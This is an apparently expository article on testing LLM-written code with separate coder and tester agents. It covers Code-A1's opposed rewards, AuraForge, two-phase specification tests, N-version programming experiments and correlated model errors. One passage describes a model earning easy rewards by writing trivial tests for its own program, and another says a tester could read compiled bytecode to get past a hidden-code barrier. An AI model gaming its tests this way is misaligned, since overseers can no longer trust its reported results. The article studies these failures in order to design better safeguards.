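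One task illustrates how a tester can use a running program without copying its output. Fable wrote a program that calculates how a rubber-like material deforms, and it matched a known solution almost exactly. Astra tried other loads and shapes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. After Fable corrected one calculation, 4 still failed. Astra also checked what happens when every point on the boundary moves by the same amount. It knew from the physics, without relying on the program, that the whole body should move by that amount too, but a point in the interior ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to an incorrect derivative, and the third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then.

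In the other 16 attempts, the tester approved a wrong program. Eight of these were on one task, which asks for the shape functions of a triangular plate element. In a separate part of the study, the two models wrote tests for the same task, and all their tests accepted the correct program and rejected every faulty one assigned to them. But the prompt in that part named the behaviour to check. A tester working with a coder has to decide what to check, so it may miss the coder's mistake even if it can write good tests on request. Hamdi and colleagues do not analyse whether the tester copied an expected value from the program's output in any of the 16 attempts.

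The compiled file was also a fairly weak barrier. Compiled Python normally keeps function names, constants and docstrings, and Python's own tools can list the compiled instructions. A tester that used these tools on a compiled `shipping_fee` would find the comparison with 100. Running the program in another container that accepts inputs and returns only outputs would prevent this.

### Opposed rewards for coder and tester

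The choice between hiding and showing the code also arises when researchers train models to write code and tests. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Some researchers have one model write both the programs and the tests. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this creates a dilemma. If the model can see its own program when it writes the tests, it can earn easy rewards with trivial tests that the program is sure to pass. Without seeing the program, it writes tests that are too general to find that program's particular bugs. Wang, Yan and colleagues did not train such a model themselves, but they support the claim about easy rewards with earlier work on reward tampering.

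Code-A1 instead trains two models with opposed rewards. The coder gains when its program passes the tests, and the tester gains when the program fails them, so the tester can read the program without having a reason to go easy on it. The system also keeps a list of tests that earlier programs failed. If p_old is the share of these old tests that the new program passes, p_new is its pass rate on new tests and v is the share of new tests that are valid, the rewards are

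coder: ½ (p_old + p_new)

tester: ½ v + ½ × ½ (p_old − p_new + 1).

Suppose a program passes 80 per cent of the old tests and 40 per cent of the new ones, and four of the five new tests are valid. The coder's reward is 0.6. The tester's reward is 0.75, made up of 0.4 for validity and 0.35 for difficulty. If the program had passed all the new tests, the tester's reward would have been 0.6. The validity term keeps the tester from earning its reward with nonsensical tests that no program could pass.

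Wang and colleagues trained small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on 9,688 programming problems. They compared Code-A1 against two alternatives, training on human-written tests and using a single model that wrote its tests without seeing the program. The table gives the average percentage of correct programs on three benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Human-written tests | One model, code hidden from tester | Code-A1 |
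|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 did best at every model size, but by a small margin that almost disappears for the largest model. The clearest evidence for showing the tester the code comes from a run that trained the smallest models the same way but hid the program from the tester. The coder's average fell from 56.95 to 55.00. The tester also wrote fewer correct tests, and its correct tests caught fewer mutants.

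One problem asks for all distinct sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The coder's program passed the human-written tests but could return the same set twice when the list contained repeated numbers. By the end of training, the tester was writing tests with lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which expose that bug.

This does not mean that a tester in everyday development should read the code. During training, Code-A1 had a correct solution to every problem and ran each test on it. If the tester's expected value was wrong, the system corrected it and kept the test. A tester that copied a bug from the program would lose part of its reward, but the wrong value would never reach the suite. The tester's prompt also labelled every program "Buggy Code", so the tester had little reason to trust it. When Wang and colleagues later used the trained models to choose the best of 16 programs,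 with no correct solution to rely on, they hid the programs from the tester.

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained testers that read faulty programs, and measured their choice of inputs separately from their prediction of the outputs. When the testers were rewarded separately for exposing a bug and for predicting the correct output, 62.6 per cent of their inputs would have exposed the bug with the right expected output. Only 30.1 per cent of their tests both exposed the bug and had the right output, so the testers gave the wrong output for about half of their useful inputs. When only tests that achieved both were rewarded, the testers chose safer inputs, and their success rate was still about 30 per cent. Inputs that expose bugs are often unusual cases whose results are hard to work out, so a tester may find the right place to look in the code and still need help predicting the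 output.

### Checking a test against a known fix

Sometimes a correct program already exists, as when a team has fixed a bug and wants a test that would have caught it. The fix can confirm that a test works, but the expected result should come from the requirement. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to security tests used to train coding agents. It starts from old vulnerabilities with known fixes. An agent describes the attack and the effect that a secure program must prevent, then writes tests for that effect without tying them to where or how the original fix was made.

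A program can stop an unauthorised visitor by refusing the request or by redirecting the visitor to a login page. If the original fix refuses the request, a test based on it might reject the redirect, although both are secure. AuraForge's test checks only that the visitor cannot get in.

The system then runs the tests on the vulnerable and fixed programs in fresh environments. It accepts a suite only if both runs finish without test errors and at least one test fails on the vulnerable program and passes on the fixed one. Wang and colleagues report that, for tasks that also had human-written security tests, AuraForge's tests wrongly rejected secure programs 83 per cent less often than the human-written ones.

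The agent that writes the tests can see both versions of the program, so only its instructions keep it from copying details of the fix into the tests. To detect copying, the team needs to run the tests on a second secure program that is written differently, because a test that relies on a copied detail will always pass on the original fix.

A shop that has corrected `total > 100` to `total >= 100` can use the same method. The tester reads in the specification that the fee at 100 euros is 0, writes a test for it, and checks that the test fails on the old program and passes on the new one. If it fails on both, either the test is wrong or the fix is incomplete, and comparing the test with the specification shows which.

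### Writing specification-based tests first

Sion and April's two-phase procedure tries to get the benefit of the code without giving up independent tests. Let A be the tests from the specification-only phase and B the tests that the tester adds after reading the program P. If A is complete before the tester sees any of the code, then

Pr(A | S, P) = Pr(A | S),

and nothing the tester reads later can change that. B may depend on P. But the combined suite rejects a program if any test in A or B fails, so adding B cannot make it miss a bug that A has caught. In this respect the procedure is safer than showing the tester the code at the start, when a single misreading can spoil the whole suite.

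This argument assumes that nobody edits A afterwards. Suppose A contains a test that expects a fee of 0 for a 100-euro order. The tester then reads the shop's faulty code and adds a test that expects a fee of 5 for the same order. No program can pass both tests, so the contradiction exposes the copied value. That protection is lost if the tester can resolve the contradiction by changing the first test. A also offers no protection for cases it doesn't test. If it covers only orders of 60 and 150 euros, nothing in it contradicts the new test, which will fail when someone corrects the code.

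The second phase had a small measured advantage. After the correction to the software, both phases together caught 221 of the 230 faults, compared with 216 for the specification-only tester, and used almost twice as many tokens. They also produced more false alarms. Even with the crashing tests repaired, the two-phase suites would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, compared with 6 for each single-phase tester using the same model. A smaller share of their oracles was false, but a suite with tests from both phases has more chances to contain a false one.

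Writing the specification-based tests first did not clearly help either, since the tester that had the code from the start caught 219 faults. Sion and April conclude that the specification-only phase accounts for most of the fault detection, because its tests caught 27 faults that the second phase missed, while the second phase added only 7. However, this difference partly reflects the order of the phases, since the tester could see the first set of tests during the second phase and had little reason to repeat them. Its second-phase tests caught 84 per cent of the faults, whereas a tester that read the code without an earlier phase caught about 94 per cent.

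On correct programs, then, the order makes little difference to detection. The case for writing specification-based tests first depends on faulty programs, where the evidence is indirect. The experiments with buggy code make it likely that a tester that reads the code first will write worse tests, but nobody has compared the two orders on the same faulty programs.

Freezing a test also preserves its mistakes. In two of Sion and April's runs, tests required the service to accept passwords with characters that the computer cannot encode. The specification does not say whether it must, and running the tests on the correct reference program did not reveal the problem because they passed. A team that freezes tests needs a way to correct them. It can allow repairs to the setup at any time, but changing an expected result should require a clause in the specification that supports it and a decision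 by someone who has not read the code.

The second phase can also be stricter. A tester that reads the code could propose only inputs, and a tester without the code could then work out the expected results from the specification. In the shop, the code reader would suggest orders of 99, 100 and 101 euros and a change of address after the first calculation, but would not mention any fees. This resembles Code-A1's training, with a second tester in place of the correct solution. None of these experiments tried splitting the work between two testers this way. The specification-based tests would still have to come first, because if the implementer forgot the surcharge for islands, nothing in the code would lead a reader to suggest an order to Crete.

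## Errors that isolated agents still share

Even if no information leaks, the shop's tester may misread "100 euros or more" as "more than 100", just as the implementer did. The faulty program then passes the tests, and no barrier between the two agents could have prevented this.

An agent that writes both the code and the tests often makes the same mistake in both. Hamdi and colleagues found this in 28.5 per cent of the failed finite element runs. A second agent in a fresh context can catch such mistakes only where it reads the specification differently.

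### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers of aircraft and railway software faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions side by side and uses the majority result. Some engineers proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting the output wherever they agreed. Both methods assume that separately written programs rarely fail together. A tester agent's work resembles the second method, since a test passes when the program's output agrees with the tester's own reading of the specification.

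Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, based on simulated radar echoes and 15 conditions, many of them geometric. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities exposed by an earlier experiment elsewhere. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program from the earlier experiment.

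Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs if failures were independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities, so similar training at one university does not explain the result. In one case, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one student checked whether the angle at one of the points was 0 degrees but forgot that the points also line up at 180. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson attribute these common faults to difficult parts of the problem and think that none came from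 ambiguity in the specification. They also suggest that common faults may be the most likely to survive testing.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers objected that the critics had described their work inaccurately.

### Why errors coincide without any contact

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programmers who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee consider the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on each input. If this proportion varies across inputs, failures cluster on the ones that are difficult for everyone.

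The same reasoning applies to agents reading a specification. Let q(x) be the probability that an agent with a fresh context misreads clause x. Two such agents work separately, so both misread that clause with probability q(x)². The average over all clauses is

E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q).

If misreadings were independent across the whole specification, the joint probability would be only the first term, (E[q])². The excess is the variance, Var(q), which is zero only if every clause is equally easy to misread.

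Suppose agents misread nine clauses in ten with probability 0.02 and the remaining one in ten with probability 0.5. The average is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068. Independence would predict that both agents misread a clause in 0.068², or about 0.46 per cent, of cases. The model gives

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0254,

or about 2.5 per cent, which is over five times as often. If the implementer has misread a clause, the probability that the tester has misread it too is 0.0254/0.068, or 37 per cent, although the tester misreads only 6.8 per cent of clauses overall.

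Nearly 99 per cent of the joint misreadings in this example concern the difficult clauses, so halving the error rate on the easy ones would barely reduce the total. Rewriting the difficult clauses to be as clear as the others would reduce joint misreadings from 2.5 to 0.04 per cent.

The example assumes that each clause has one natural misreading, as "100 euros or more" probably does. If a clause had two equally tempting misreadings, two agents that both got it wrong would choose the same one only half the time. The other half of the time, a test on an input where their readings give different results would fail and reveal the problem.

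Testing can make the remaining errors more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, which builds on Eckhardt and Lee's model, examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. An implementer that has removed its easy mistakes may be left mainly with mistakes a tester would also make.

### The missile experiment with coding agents

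*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with five agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex, and 23 models. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed on a million inputs | 6 | 27 |
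| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |

Switching to a different agent system often made no difference. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different systems where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the shared failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle is enough to contain them.

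Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this seems too strong. The circle mistake is an error in geometry, and clearer wording might not have prevented it. The specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles, but that affected fewer programs than the circle mistake did. The models may also have learned the same mistake from shared training data, which Ron and colleagues list as a possible influence on the results.

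Combining programs still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. But one very bad program accounted for 218 of the 387, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Twelve models, most of them small or no longer current, wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, the researchers compared the benefit of majority voting with the benefit it would have had if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three programs achieved 43 per cent of that potential benefit overall, 27 per cent when all three came from the same model and 44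 per cent when they came from at least two models.

Asking models for unconventional solutions had little effect, so telling a tester to think differently from the implementer will probably not help much either. Failures overlapped more on edge cases than on ordinary inputs, but part of that difference may be an artefact, because there were about twice as many edge-case tests and the overlap score grows with the number of tests.

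The researchers read some of the faulty programs and found that the overlap in failures could understate how much the programs had in common. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. So a tester that shares the implementer's misunderstanding might still expose the bug by accident, if the misunderstanding leads to a different wrong answer in the test.

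Both experiments compare programs with other programs, so they show only indirectly how often a tester would miss an implementer's bug. A tester can choose inputs whose results are easy to work out, whereas the program has to handle every input. Sion and April used separate testers, but they observed no shared misreadings because all the implementer's programs were correct.

### Agreement on the same wrong answer

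The worked example assumed that agents misreading the same clause would misread it in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar effect with multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

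If the agents agree on 60 per cent of the clauses they both misread, which are 2.5 per cent of the total, they would share the same wrong reading of about 1.5 per cent of all clauses. These numbers may not carry over to programming. Some wrong answers to a multiple-choice question are more tempting than others, so random choice is a low baseline for agreement, and a tester has no list of answers to choose from. In the shop, though, there are so few possible fees that two agents who get the fee wrong will often choose the same one.

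After adjusting for accuracy and other factors, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found instead that the errors of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies measure different things. Strong models may avoid many simple errors that weaker models share, but still choose the same wrong answer on difficult questions.

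### When a different model makes a worse tester

A tester from another provider has its own probability of misreading each clause. If the two probabilities are q₁(x) and q₂(x), both agents misread a clause with average probability

E[q₁q₂] = E[q₁] · E[q₂] + Cov(q₁, q₂).

The covariance is smaller if the second model has trouble with different clauses. However, a weaker model has a larger average E[q₂], which can cancel the benefit. In the following hypothetical comparison, the implementer is the model from the earlier example.

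| | Tester with the same model | Weaker tester from another provider |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads an easy clause | 2% | 10% |
| Misreads a difficult clause | 50% | 60% |
| Both agents misread a clause | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Only the tester misreads it | 4.3% | 11.8% |

The weaker tester's errors are less correlated with the implementer's. The two misread the same clause about three times as often as they would if their errors were independent, compared with over five times when the tester and implementer use the same model. But the weaker tester misses more of the implementer's mistakes and rejects correct behaviour almost three times as often. Using both testers would lower the share of mistakes that go undetected to about 1.5 per cent, since all three agents would have to misread the clause, but it would produce more false alarms than either tester alone.

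In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the best combination of two models solved 97 per cent of problems by majority vote, while the stronger of the two solved 98 per cent on its own. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, less accurate models scored too high because the key contained some of their mistakes. More accurate models scored too low because some of their correct answers disagreed with the key. A weak tester likewise underrates a good implementer when it rejects correct code. In Sion and April's experiment, the tester from another provider found fewer seeded faults than the tester that used the implementer's model.

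A team that wants a tester from another provider should therefore first compare the candidates on programs with known faults. If they do about equally well, the one from another provider is probably the better choice.

### When the specification comes from the code

When one agent misreads a clause, the other may still read it correctly and disagree, but that chance disappears if someone changes the specification to match the code. Suppose an agent changes the shop's specification to "orders above 100 euros ship free" because that is what the faulty code does. A tester that reads the new sentence correctly will approve the bug, and its tests will look excellent because they agree with both the specification and the program.

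A swap test that uses the same specification in both groups would show no leakage, because the tester learns about the program only through the specification. To detect the leak, the developer has to start the swap before anyone writes or revises the specification, so that each version of the program has a specification based on it.

Liang and colleagues call the origin of a specification its provenance and recommend recording it separately from what the tester may read. Even a clean record of the tester's file access does not show what the specification's author had read.

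*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why people might still write a specification from the code and tests. The benchmark reconstructs how 73 features in open-source projects grew over 2 to 10 stages. Coding agents build each feature stage by stage on top of their own earlier code, and hidden tests check the result. The projects' histories contained code changes and tests but no complete requirements, so a specification agent read each stage's code change and the tests that the change had made pass. It then wrote the requirements, along with the names, constants and error messages that the tests needed.

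Letting the specification agent see the hidden tests is a sensible way to make a benchmark fair, since an implementer cannot guess the exact wording of an error message. But if the original developers made a mistake and their tests accepted it, the specification agent may turn that mistake into a requirement. The requirements may also emphasise whatever the tests check, which gives the implementer indirect information about them. Cuadron and Gupta acknowledge that whoever wrote their specifications had also seen the tests.

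Wang and colleagues searched for names that appeared in the tests but not in the specifications. They also excluded five tasks whose tests required unspecified behaviour, and checked the rest by hand. These steps reduce the number of false oracles, but they also make the tests match the specifications more closely, so they are unlikely to reveal an error that both contain. The ten agents in the study passed 62.7 per cent of first stages but completed only 28.5 per cent of whole features. These scores measure how well the agents reproduced the projects' behaviour, which may differ from what the projects' users wanted.

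In everyday development, a team can keep the user's original request next to each clause of the specification and require the user to approve any change to it. A mismatch with the code should never be the only reason to change the specification. When an existing program has no specification, an agent may have to draft one from the code. Someone who knows the intended behaviour then has to check each rule. Until then, tests based on the draft are only regression tests.

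### Asking questions before coding

The most direct way to reduce shared misreadings is to clear up difficult clauses before either agent starts. In the experiment by Sion and April, testers that worked from the specification raised at least one open question in 91 per cent of runs, but they did not always ask the right ones. The documents service let users read only documents they owned. Sion and April wondered whether an administrator should be able to read every document, but no agent in any condition asked about this.

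An agent that confidently misreads a clause has no reason to ask about it. A team can look for such clauses by giving several fresh agents the same concrete inputs and comparing their answers. For the shop, it could ask five agents for the fee at 99, 100 and 101 euros. If each agent misreads the rule with probability q, all five give the same answer at 100 with probability

q⁵ + (1 − q)⁵.

If half of agents misread a clause, five agents all agree in only about 6 per cent of cases, so they almost always disagree and the team learns that it has to clarify the rule. But if 95 per cent of agents misread it, all five agree in 77 per cent of cases, nearly always on the wrong answer. Comparing answers therefore finds clauses that divide agents but usually misses those that nearly all of them misread. Using models from several providers may help catch these shared errors, but only where the models'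 misreadings differ.

The implementer and the tester should both receive the same answer, word for word, to any question about the specification. If only the implementer receives a clarification, the tester keeps working from the old wording. Knight and Leveson took questions by email and sent the answer to all the students if it concerned a general flaw in the specification.

### Approved examples and outside references

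A person can settle what a clause means with an example, such as "an order of exactly 100 euros ships free". An example is quicker to check than a page of requirements and leaves little room for misreading. The person should work out the result from the intended rule, because a busy reviewer may approve a wrong result if an agent has already filled it in.

Examples help only with the cases someone thinks of. The students in 1986 and the coding agents in 2026 received 15 examples with correct results, and their programs passed 200 further tests, but the programs still shared errors.

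Sion and April propose a more systematic document called a Verification Contract. It breaks each requirement into claims that a test could disprove, states what evidence each claim needs and lists open questions. A person approves it before the implementer starts. For the document service, one claim would be that no request by one user returns a document owned by another, whether by direct access, search or export. Sion and April did not use these contracts in their experiment, so the benefit is untested. A contract can also repeat an error in the specification if the person who approves it doesn't notice the error.

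Questions and examples do not help much if everyone involved misunderstands the problem. A reference from outside the project can reveal the mistake because its authors did not work from the same specification. In the shop, the postal service's list of island postcodes could settle which addresses need the 12-euro fee. The tester should receive the list itself, since two models may remember it wrongly in the same way.

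An older program can provide expected results for thousands of inputs, as the trusted program did for Knight and Leveson. They acknowledge that it could in principle have shared a fault with all 27 students' programs, but consider this very unlikely. A reference program can also turn one acceptable reading of the specification into the only correct one. In the 2026 experiment, the specification allowed two ways of comparing an angle with a limit, which can give different answers when the angle and the limit are almost equal. The reference program used one, so programs that used the other counted as wrong.

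The shop's previous checkout program would be a good reference for rules that have not changed, such as how to round a total, but it cannot supply the expected fee for a new free-shipping rule. If the old and new programs disagree about an unchanged rule, someone has to find out which one is right, because the old program may have been charging customers the wrong amount for years.
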